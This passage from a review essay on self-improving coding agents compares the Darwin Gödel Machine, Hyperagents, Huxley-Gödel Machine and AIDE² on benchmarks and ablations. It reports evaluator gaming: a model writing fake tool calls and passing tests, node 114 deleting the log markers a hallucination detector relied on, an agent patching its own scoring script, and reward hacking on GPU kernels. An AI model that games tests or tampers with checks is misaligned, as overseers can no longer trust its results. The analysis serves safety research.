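and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Suppose one agent solves half its tasks and has four working children, while another solves 30 per cent and has none. Their weights are 0.10 and 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to become the next parent.

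The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The agent edits the project's code, and hidden tests check the result. Because testing is expensive, Zhang and colleagues tested in stages. Every child attempted ten tasks, and children that could still edit code attempted 50 more. An agent that solved over 40 per cent of these 60 and ranked among the archive's top two was tested on another 140. The second benchmark, Polyglot, is a set of programming exercises in six languages.

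The agents could not edit the model's weights, the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The Hyperagents system later loosened some of these restrictions. However, the prompt for o1 contained the hidden tests for the failed task, so details of the answers could reach the agent's code through o1's proposals. Zhang and colleagues asked o1 for changes that would help on any project, read the logs and edits, and found no sign of memorized answers.

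After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. A leading open-source agent designed by people solved 51.0 per cent of the same 200 tasks. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the tasks used for selection and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so the selection tasks were not easier to begin with. The statistical models of selection predict a gap like this seven-point one, because the best agent was chosen partly for luck on the selection tasks or for edits that suited them.

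Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, selection tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system made no progress on Polyglot. With a fixed editor, as in AIDE²'s main run, it still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. Most of the improvement therefore did not require agents to get better at editing themselves. The rest is consistent with agents getting better at it, and so is the share of children that could still edit code, which was 51 per cent in the full system and 33 per cent with the fixed editor. But the two runs soon had different parents to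 work on, and the full system cost more than twice as much, so this is not the controlled comparison of early and late editors that Chen and colleagues ask for.

Always choosing the best agent as parent imitates the system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025). In that paper's run, which took 15 rounds and cost about $7,000, the share of tasks solved in a sample of 50 from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17 to 53 per cent. The rise was uneven, with 47 per cent solved in round 9, 27 per cent in round 13 and 53 per cent in round 14.

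Their proxy also rewarded economy:

*U* = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

with *U* cut in half if the agent ran out of time. Under this formula, an agent that gave up on every problem at once would earn 0.5. An agent that solved every problem, but spent $10 and nearly five minutes on each, would earn barely more. The search never settled on giving up, as the rising benchmark scores show, so a serious flaw in a proxy can sit unused for a whole run. Robeyns and colleagues also had a second model watch the agent and cancel runs that went astray. The code for this overseer lay inside the edit boundary, where a rewrite could have weakened it.

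### What the agents changed, and where the gains held

A software engineer would recognize most of the surviving edits as sensible. In the lineage of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent on SWE-bench, one edit let the agent view part of a file by line number. Another swapped the tool that overwrote whole files for one that replaces a single passage and makes no change if that passage occurs more than once. A third made the agent start again, up to three attempts in all, if its repair was empty or changed only test files. Later edits had the agent produce several repairs, keep a record of what it had already tried, and use a model to pick the best repair.

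Robeyns and colleagues' agent also began with a tool that could only overwrite files, and it soon wrote faster ones. In round 9 it added a tool that parses Python code to find where a name is defined. Robeyns and colleagues remark that this may have exploited their tasks being mostly in Python. They also attribute much of the early gain to speed, because the five-minute limit had kept the starting agent from doing all that its model could. An agent that finishes in time is more useful, but part of the rise from 17 to 53 per cent came from overcoming a time limit that the experimenters had set.

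Zhang and colleagues ran their best agents with other models and on the other benchmark to separate general improvements from tricks that suit one test.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
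| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did well on every benchmark tested. On Polyglot, it scored within two points of the agent that had evolved there, even though its own evolution included no Polyglot tasks. This is plausible because better tools for reading and editing files help with almost any programming job.

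The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench, or nine tasks in 200, which is about the size of the sampling error. With either Claude model, it gained little more than a point even on Polyglot. The Polyglot figures hardly support the conclusion that Zhang and colleagues draw from both benchmarks, that the improvements carry over between models. The agent had evolved with o3-mini, which solved 14.2 per cent of Polyglot tasks with the starting agent, compared with 32.0 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Perhaps the edits mainly fixed difficulties with the original tools that o3-mini had and the Claude models did not.

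Transfer between programming languages worked better. When Zhang and colleagues ran the loop only on Polyglot's Python tasks, the resulting agent did about as well in the other languages as one that had evolved on all the languages.

There is little evidence that either system improved outside programming. Robeyns and colleagues ran a second experiment on competition mathematics and science questions, in which the agent could pass problems to o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length. o3-mini alone scores 87 per cent on the mathematics questions and 79 per cent on the science questions. The full agent averaged 76 per cent at the start and improved little. It added components such as a geometry specialist and a checker for mathematical answers, but Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of these interrupted reasoning that o3-mini did better alone.

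### One fix for invented tool use, and one fake

The clearest case of evaluator tampering in these experiments began as an attempt to make the agents more honest. When its input contained a long history of tool calls, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one log it listed six passing tests that had never run. Sakana AI, where several of the researchers worked, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the false log became part of the agent's input, and the agent carried on as though its repair had passed.

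Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 iterations, scoring agents on how well they avoided inventing tool calls. They tested each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks because they reasoned that an agent that invents tool calls on one task will probably do so on others. The agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran, so markers in the model's own text showed that the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could earn up to 1 point on each task for a log without imitations. If the log was clean, it could earn up to 1 more for using tools in every call to Claude, so an agent could not reach the top score by avoiding tools. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

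Two agents stood out. Node 96, named for its place in the archive, scored 1.67, the score that two perfect tasks and one half-successful task would give. Its ancestors had first improved the logging, so that the agent could tell when a tool had not run, and then tried several remedies. One was to delete the invented passage from the model's output. The model still invents results, but this keeps them out of the input for later steps, where they caused the harm. Zhang and colleagues judged it a partial solution and found no gaming in it.

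Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Its code no longer wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The code recorded the same facts (the tool's name, input and result) under new labels, and a comment described the change as a structured format. The detector searched for the old markers, so it found no imitations, even though the model was still inventing tool calls.

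The edit looks like tidying when read on its own. Nothing in it shows that the model intended to defeat the detector, and selection would have favoured the edit with or without that intent. If the system had returned its highest-scoring node, it would have returned node 114. The researchers caught the edit because the archive stores every change in the lineage and they read those changes.

The detector was outside the edit boundary, and Zhang and colleagues had hidden its code from the agents. They found that this kind of hacking was more frequent when the code was visible, but they give no rates. Hiding the code could not remove the weakness, because the detector relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent can fail in a similar way, since it leaves its utility function alone but can corrupt the function's input. Zhang and colleagues could have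 exposed the imitated calls again by putting the logging code outside the boundary as well, or by rerunning node 114 with the original logging.

The main runs on coding tasks produced no comparable case, and Zhang and colleagues report no harmful behaviour in those agents. However, the coding scores measured only whether repairs passed, and later tests of Darwin Gödel Machine archives found authorization failures.

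### Good coders and good ancestors

All these systems use a score on ordinary coding tasks to choose which agents should edit agent code, on the reasoning that self-modification is itself a coding task. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a change that makes an agent better at inspecting a project's files, which may also help it inspect its own files.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption. For every agent in the finished trees of three systems, they compared the figure that the system had used to judge the agent with the best score that any of its descendants reached. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, the figure depends on the agent's own performance. In Wang and colleagues' system, it is the total number of tests passed by the agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants)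 divided by the total number taken. They left out the branch containing the best descendant when they computed the correlations, so that the clade figure would not include the score it was being compared with.

| Basis for judging an agent | Correlation with best descendant, SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own performance (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Own performance (Self-Improving Coding Agent) | 0.444 | 0.274 |
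| Performance of the clade (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.778 | 0.626 |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none. The square of each correlation is the share of the variation among best descendants that the measure accounts for. On SWE-bench, an agent's own performance accounts for 8 to 20 per cent of that variation, and its clade's performance accounts for about 60 per cent.

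Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent's coding skill and its ability to produce good descendants are different properties. That may be right, but noise would produce some of the same pattern. Many agents take only a few dozen tests, and a noisy score predicts poorly even if the underlying skill predicts well. A clade's figure is less noisy because it pools the tests of many agents. The outcome being predicted is also biased, because the best of many descendants tends to score higher than the best of a few, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine gives more descendants to the clades it rates highly. Their table weights agents by the number of tests behind each figure. Without the weights, the clade's lead on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.512 against 0.406 and 0.444, while its lead on Polyglot grows.

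Under either explanation, an agent's own score is a weak reason to make it the next parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine randomly draws a plausible success rate for each clade, based on the results so far, and the agent whose clade gets the highest rate becomes the parent. It also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one, so a poor child doesn't use up a full round of tests.

Wang and colleagues then ran all three systems from the same starting agent, with 800 test attempts each.

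| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

On SWE-bench, the lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks out of 60, and those tasks had guided the search, so the lead is weak evidence of which system finds better agents. The reduction in computer time is more substantial, from 1,231 processor-hours to 517. The Self-Improving Coding Agent broke down after 360 attempts, when its self-edits repeatedly produced more text than the model could take in. It always assigns the editing to the best agent so far, which doesn't help if that agent has become hard to edit.

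A larger run provides better evidence that such gains are real. In a run of 8,000 test attempts on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, the best agent's score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent with the model GPT-5 mini. Wang and colleagues then tested it on the 207 problems in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that are not also in SWE-bench Verified. The starting agent solved 34.8 per cent of these and the evolved agent 40.1 per cent. About two thirds of the gain therefore held on unseen problems, although the 5.3-point difference is eleven problems, which is close to the sampling error. A well-known hand-designed agent solved one problem fewer than the evolved agent.

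### Frozen models, few runs and a worn-out benchmark

In all these experiments the language models' weights stayed frozen. This makes the results easier to interpret, because any lasting change in behaviour must come from code and prompts that people can read. It also limits what the experiments can show about drift. They can show that selection came to favour a missing marker or an ignored budget, but they can't show drift in the model's own goals, if it has any, because the loop never retrains the model.

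Frozen weights also limit improvement, and stronger models may leave less for a scaffold to add. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its original run. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it gained 13 with GPT-5 mini, whose starting score was twice as high. That run was also much shorter on scale, so the higher starting score may not explain the smaller gain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models need only simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, but they expect tools, memory and parallel attempts to remain useful on harder work.

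There are few runs because each is expensive. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and it averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there over the reduced versions is unlikely to be luck. Their SWE-bench result comes from one run, as does the main result of Robeyns and colleagues. Node 114 is one agent from one archive, and with so few runs researchers can establish that evaluator tampering happens but cannot estimate how often.

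Later work has also found faults in the benchmark itself. Epoch AI's reference page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels it "Flawed". Brand and Denain, reviewing it for Epoch AI, found that it mostly tests simple bug fixes in well-known projects and rated the risk of contamination (models having seen the answers in training) as high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Many of the tests rejected correct repairs, for instance because a repair used a different name for a new function. Even if every problem outside the audit is sound, about 16 per cent of the benchmark is defective.

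OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce details of the official repairs from memory. The four examples it gives are all among the 200 problems on which Zhang and colleagues scored their best agents. OpenAI tested newer models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this doesn't prove that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had memorized the same answers. Memory alone also wouldn't explain a rise from 20 to 50 per cent, because the starting agent and the evolved agent used the same model. But a better scaffold could help a model use an answer it partly remembers, and that wouldn't help on problems the model hadn't seen. Wang and colleagues responded to such concerns by testing their agent on SWE-bench-Live, a more recent benchmark. With a newer model, it solved 27.0 per cent of the problems in the "Lite" set, compared with 24.7 per cent for the previous leader.

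Passing the tests is also a weaker standard than the one working programmers apply. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed AI agents' pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) that had passed the automatic grader. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. Similar reviewers could compare repairs by the first and last agents in a lineage to measure how much of a 30-point gain consists of work that a project would accept.

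## Experiments in which the method of improvement can be rewritten too

### A meta agent that edits itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents rewrote their own code, but the step that planned each edit stayed fixed and used a prompt written for coding. The designers also assumed that agents that are better at coding are better at rewriting themselves. This may not hold outside programming, because practice at writing poetry, for example, would not make an agent better at rewriting its own tools.

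*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the previously fixed step rewritable. A hyperagent is one program with two parts: a task agent, which does the work that the evaluator scores, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. Zhang and colleagues kept the older system's archive and its preference for parents that score well and have few working children. They released the system in March 2026 and revised the paper in November.

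Both agents start out crude. The task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the reply. The meta agent has a shell, a file editor and a one-line prompt to modify any part of the code, with no stated goal. It also receives the location of the earlier evaluation results and the number of iterations remaining.

| Open to rewriting | Fixed |
|---|---|
| Prompts and the code that reads the model's replies | The evaluator and the tasks |
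| Tools, memory and logs | The language models |
| Error handling and control flow | The number of iterations |
| The number and arrangement of model calls | The rule for choosing parents, except in one experiment |

Zhang and colleagues held the second column fixed for safety, to prevent gaming of the evaluation and to keep runs comparable. They also ran the agents' code in containers without general network access and hid the test tasks from both parts of the program. They acknowledge that hiding them does not stop an agent from gaming the training score.

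### Results on coding, paper review and robots

With an editable meta agent, the median score of five runs on the full Polyglot benchmark, the set of programming exercises from the earlier experiments, rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score had risen from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent with the same models and number of iterations. The editable meta agent therefore brought no clear advantage in coding, the one field where the older system's assumption about skills is plausible.

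The other experiments combined two jobs in each run of 100 iterations. In paper review, the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In reward design, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the held-out test, the agent had to write a new function that would get the robot's torso as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

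| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| First meta agent does all the editing | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customized by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
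| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates how much the agents learned about judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because its replies were not in the required format, and Zhang and colleagues say that part of the early improvement was learning that format. One intermediate agent accepted 99 per cent of papers and judged about 49 per cent correctly, so an agent that always replied "accept" in the correct format would score roughly 0.5. The remaining 0.2 or so reflects telling good papers from bad. The lead over the human-designed reviewer is eight papers in 100, and the confidence interval includes the reviewer's score.

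The format problem also affects the comparison with a fixed meta agent. A median of zero means that in at least three of five runs, the first meta agent made edits for 100 iterations without producing a reviewer that got a single test paper right. Hyperagents did significantly better, but much of that difference may come from whether the meta agent detected a formatting error.

Hyperagents were not significantly better on either job than the hand-customized system, which is the more demanding comparison. Its designers had replaced the coding prompt with instructions for a model to read the task, the results and the log, then plan one general improvement. Hyperagents reached about the same level without that help. They found a useful substitute for a competent engineer's instructions, but the experiment gives little evidence that they found anything better.

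In the robot task, a reward that differs from the test measure can lead to a higher score than one that matches it, so a mismatch between the two is not necessarily drift. The existing solution rewards torso height directly, which is what the test measures, and it produces a robot that stands as tall as it can. A jump gets the torso higher, but the robot has to crouch first, and a reward for height alone discourages crouching. Hyperagents almost always wrote reward functions that led to jumping, while the customized system often got stuck at standing.

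The gap between proxy and aim is clearer in paper review. The score measures agreement with past decisions, regardless of the quality of the reasoning, so an agent that learns a conference's prejudices scores well. Zhang and colleagues also did not control for models having memorized published decisions.

### Memory, records and a correction for bias

The early edits to the reviewer changed its attitude. One told it to be rigorous and critical and to reject by default, but this approach proved unreliable. According to a note from iteration 54, language models respond better to structured procedures than to instructions about attitude. The reviewer then began to list a paper's weaknesses against a checklist before applying explicit decision rules. For the robot, the largest early gain came from a document listing the simulator's variables, because the agent had been using invented variables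 in its functions.

The meta agent also wrote code that made later editing easier. One routine summarized recent evaluation results and added the summary to the meta agent's prompt. A performance tracker stored every version's score and compared the average of the last five scores with the average of the previous five. Another routine produced advice to make large design changes when many iterations remained and cautious fixes when few did.

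A memory file held explanations as well as scores. It recorded that version 55 judged 63 per cent of papers correctly but was too harsh, accepting only 25 per cent, and that version 64 was better balanced, with 61 per cent accuracy. Version 66's accuracy had then fallen to 52 per cent, and it accepted 94 per cent of papers. The meta agent blamed phrases such as "critical yet fair" in the prompt and planned a new prompt that would reject 55 to 65 per cent of papers. It had also written a check that warned when one answer dominated the predictions. In one case, the check led to a correction that raised accuracy from 49 to 63 per cent.

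No one had asked for these tools, but they are familiar engineering practice, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the model doing the editing, would have seen many examples in training. The target of rejecting 55 to 65 per cent shows a risk of using them. A memory of past scores helps a meta agent find real faults, but it also helps the agent learn how often each answer is correct in a benchmark.

### Measuring the ability to improve

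To test whether the meta agents had become better at their job, Zhang and colleagues defined a score called improvement@k, or imp@k. They give a meta agent *M* a starting task agent *A* and let it produce up to *k* new task agents from *A* and its descendants. *M* itself stays frozen. Then

imp@k = (score of the best new agent) − (score of *A*)

where validation tasks decide which new agent is best and separate test tasks supply the scores. If the starting agent scores 0.20 and the best of 50 descendants scores 0.45, imp@50 is 0.25.

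The new job was to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a subject absent from the earlier runs. Each solution has an expert's grade of 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and the score is the share of grades that the agent matches. From each earlier run on papers and robots, Zhang and colleagues took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it most. They used a discounted average,

*G*(*i*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ (α_j − α_i) × 0.6^*d*

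where *D* is the set of *i*'s descendants, α is an agent's score and *d* is the number of edits between *i* and descendant *j*. A child that gains 0.10 adds 0.06 to the sum, and a grandchild with the same gain adds 0.036. This criterion looks for good ancestors directly, which an agent's own score does poorly.

They then separated the two parts of each transferred hyperagent by removing the edits to one part or the other.

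| Part carried over from the earlier run | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

When Zhang and colleagues did the same with agents from the hand-customized Darwin Gödel Machine, the median was 0.0. The "meta agent" row reports something close to the controlled comparison of early and late editors that Chen and colleagues ask for. The late editor did better in every run, which is good evidence that hyperagents became better at producing improvements. The budgets were not quite equal, because an evolved meta agent can make more model calls within an iteration, up to a time limit.

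It is harder to judge how much they improved, because these starting agents also scored zero for replying in the wrong format. Answering "7" every time would score 0.35 if 35 per cent of the solutions deserve full marks, the figure given in one evolved grader's prompt. The first meta agent was also a weak baseline, because its prompt contained no instruction to improve anything. In a further experiment, the whole system ran on mathematics grading for 200 iterations with the meta agent free to change. It reached 0.640 when it started from transferred hyperagents and 0.610 when it started from the crude initial agent, a difference that was not significant. The transferred skills gave the system a head start, but the untrained system could acquire what it needed during the run.

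Zhang and colleagues also used a transferred meta agent to improve an existing grader written by experts. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent, mainly because the new grader recognized more of the partly correct solutions. The average size of its errors hardly changed, from 0.178 to 0.175. One edit gave the grader the proportions of scores to expect: about 35 per cent of solutions at 7 points, 35 per cent at 0, 24 per cent at 1 and 6 per cent at 6. Any accuracy gained from those figures would come from matching the usual spread of scores instead of assessing the proofs, so it would carry over to held-out tasks from the same benchmark but could disappear with a stronger or weaker group of solvers.

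### Letting the agents choose the parents

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues moved the rule for choosing parents inside the edit boundary. The rule began as a random draw, and at each iteration the newest agent's version of it picked the next parent. In every run, the meta agent soon replaced the draw with a version of a standard formula called an upper confidence bound. The formula ranks each agent by

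score + *c* × √(ln(*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1))

where *N* is the number of children so far, *n* is how many of them this agent produced, and *c* sets the weight of exploration. With 50 children in all, the square root is 1.98 for an agent that has none of them and 0.63 for an agent with nine, so neglected agents get their turn. Later edits added bonuses for diversity and for recent versions, and some made the search explore more when scores stopped rising.

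The average test score over the two jobs was 0.428 with random parents, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the rule people had designed. None of these differences was significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the evolved rules became too complicated and too sensitive. The set-up also put little selection pressure on the rules. An agent's score depended on its papers and robots, so an agent with a bad rule for choosing parents could still score well and pass the rule on.

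### Public feedback and a private grade

AIDE² puts the protection against gaming in a different place. It has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a public score to raise, for instance the accuracy of a model that the code trains. The agent edits, runs and scores the code until it has spent a fixed sum of money, then hands in one solution. Private data that the agent never sees determine how good that solution is. An agent's grade is the average over *T* tasks,

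*g*(*a*) = (1/*T*) Σ *r*_priv(*x*_t)

where *x*_t is the solution that agent *a* hands in for task *t*. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, and rewrites the best one so far. Srikanth and colleagues ran the inner agents on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent on the more capable Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks came from machine learning, programming contests and the design of agent scaffolds.

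If a research agent tunes its solution to quirks of the public data, the solution does worse on the private data and the agent's grade falls. Grading on private data affected which rewrites were kept. Over three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score. But the grade is hidden only from the inner agent. The outer agent reads it after each proposal, and the keep rule selects on it, so for the outer loop the grade is still a proxy that can be overfit or raised by luck.

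In the main run, the loop accepted seven rewrites in 99 steps (at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85), and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's own production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The accepted rewrites raised the grade by an average of 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise, so some of the seven may have been accepted by chance.

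Results on four outside benchmarks are therefore more informative. Subscripts give the step at which each agent appeared, and the margins are one standard error.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest performance) | MLE-Bench (percentile, 0–1) | FML-Bench (improvement, %) | Weather forecasting (skill gained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
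| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The loop had not used weather forecasting or anything like it, so the weather column is the best evidence of general skill, but it comes from one task and three runs per agent. Between steps 47 and 85, only the contest benchmark shows a clear further gain. The private grade kept rising meanwhile, so the later steps may have fitted the selection tasks more than they improved research in general.

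### What the loop kept

The first research agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution. AIDE₈₅ instead keeps five styles of solution, such as conservative, aggressive and "robust and simple". It mostly chooses among them with an upper confidence bound, which belongs to the same family of rules that the hyperagents arrived at. Every five steps it also takes the best solution so far and continues it in a different style, which helps when one line of work has stalled.

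The second large change was to memory. AIDE₀ put the code and output of every earlier attempt into its prompts, which grew until some runs exceeded the model's input limit and stopped. AIDE₈₅ used a short summary instead, adding up to three recurring error messages when at least 15 per cent of its attempts had failed. By the end of a run, its prompts were between 7 and about 50 times shorter than AIDE₀'s, depending on the benchmark. Because the budget was in dollars, shorter prompts also allowed more attempts.

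One accepted feature had no effect. It penalized each top candidate for its distance from the group's median, to avoid submitting a solution that had scored high by luck. The penalty never changes the order of the candidates, and when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs, it had not altered any choice. A rewrite usually combines several edits and is graded as a whole, so useless code can be accepted along with useful code. The researchers say it is unclear which parts of the final agent matter.

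The gains carried over unevenly to stronger models. On the contest benchmark, with $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the new scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the old one. On MLE-Bench, the new scaffold made no measurable difference to Fable 5's performance.

### The fall in reward hacking

Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking on a kind of task that the loop had not used, writing GPU kernels (small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips). The agent sees its kernel's speedup over a reference version in an isolated test. The researchers then insert the kernel into a program that trains a real model. They count a case as hacking if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast as the reference in isolation but either crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup. A kernel that ran three times as fast alone and 1.1 times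 as fast in training would count.

AIDE₀ hacked on 21 of the 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program (55 per cent), AIDE₄₇ on 15 (39 per cent) and AIDE₈₅ on 12 (32 per cent). The human-built agent hacked on 15. The fall of 24 points from AIDE₀ to AIDE₈₅ would have a standard error of about 11 if the pairs were independent, but some share a kernel or a training program, so the real uncertainty may be larger. Still, the fall is notable because hacking has risen in some other loops.

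The definition also covers kernels that don't game the test. A kernel written in good faith may be fast on the test input and slow on the shapes of data that a real model uses. Better engineering would therefore lower the count, as would less gaming. More cautious optimization would lower it too, because the rate is a share of all 38 pairs and a kernel with no speedup in isolation cannot count as a hack.

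A single added sentence might explain much of the fall. Every prompt in which AIDE₈₅ asks for code includes a reminder that private data will decide the score and that the model should prefer solutions that generalize, which describes the kernel test almost exactly. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested a similarly light intervention, in which an agent criticizes its own work. It cut hacking on kernel tasks by about 17 to 19 points in some cases, but increased hacking in other settings. The comparison is rough because the agents were different, but an effect of that size would account for most of the 24-point fall.

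Srikanth and colleagues say that their data do not identify which rewrites caused the change. Besides the reminder, possible causes include the "robust and simple" style and the use of several styles instead of constantly polishing one high scorer. A small experiment could separate these by adding the reminder to AIDE₀, deleting it from AIDE₈₅, and running both again on the same 38 pairs at 20 steps each. If the reminder accounted for most of the improvement, the improvement would be real but fragile, since a later rewrite could drop the sentence to shorten the prompt.

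The paper describes reduced hacking as something the loop never explicitly optimized for. This is true of the kernel measure, but the private grade penalizes solutions that look good only on public data, a problem closely related to hacking. Selection on such a grade would favour the reminder because it helps agents score well. The result is therefore better evidence that what an evaluator hides from an agent can shape the agent's habits than that self-improvement by itself makes agents more honest.

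### When changing an evaluator is a repair

AIDE₈₅ also contains the patch for the crashing scoring script. The agent described the patch in a note as a narrow, low-risk intervention, but its own description cannot establish that the patch was a repair.

Suppose the script runs ten cases, and a solution passes nine but crashes on the tenth. The original script crashes too and awards nothing. One possible patch gives the failed case a zero, so the solution earns 0.9. Another skips the failed case and averages the rest, so the solution earns 1.0. Both patches stop a single failure from ruining the evaluation, but the second also rewards an agent for crashing on any case it would otherwise get wrong. Srikanth and colleagues do not say how the patched script counts a failure.

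Whether a change to the scoring script is a repair can be checked without guessing at motives. A repaired script should give the old scores to solutions that the old script could score. It should give the others the scores that the designers would have awarded by hand, and it should do so for every agent, including those that compete with the agent that wrote the repair. Node 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which relabelled its logs, would fail this kind of check.

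Even a correct patch makes the grades on this task harder to compare. AIDE₀'s 0.703 came from the crashing script, while the final 0.778 came from the script with the patch, which is part of AIDE₈₅. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the script and not the research, and regrading AIDE₀ with the patch would show how much. The outside benchmarks do not use the script, so their results are unaffected. The patch also means that code inside the edit boundary could change the outcome of grading that was supposed to be out of reach, and a harmful edit could have done the same. It would be safer for an agent to report such a bug and for a person to fix it outside the boundary.

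### The ignition test

In the main run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment, the ignition test, to see whether an improved agent is better at improving agents than the one that produced it. The test had two arms, each with three runs of 50 steps. Both arms began with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to be rewritten. AIDE₄₇ did the rewriting in one arm, and the human-built agent did it in the other.

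The final grades averaged 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as the editor and 0.782 with the human-built agent. The average got close to its final level after about 20 steps with AIDE₄₇ and about 40 with the human-built agent. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, because the runs within each arm varied and three runs are too few to support a claim about speed. They conclude only that AIDE₄₇ was not obviously worse as the editor. A firmer answer would need more runs and outside tests of every final agent, which they describe as prohibitively expensive.

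The main run also continued from AIDE₄₇ with the human-built editor, and it ended at 0.778 after 52 further proposals. The similar final scores could mean that the editors are equally good, or that the selection tasks leave little room for scores above 0.78. In the second case, a better editor would differ only in how quickly it reached that level. Harder tasks would help distinguish between these explanations.

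The hyperagents' head start on mathematics grading also ended in similar final results, but their early advantage was far clearer than AIDE₄₇'s. This is probably because it is easier to show that a system has improved its method of improvement when the original method was poor. The hyperagents' first meta agent had a one-line prompt, whereas AIDE₄₇ had to beat two years of professional work.

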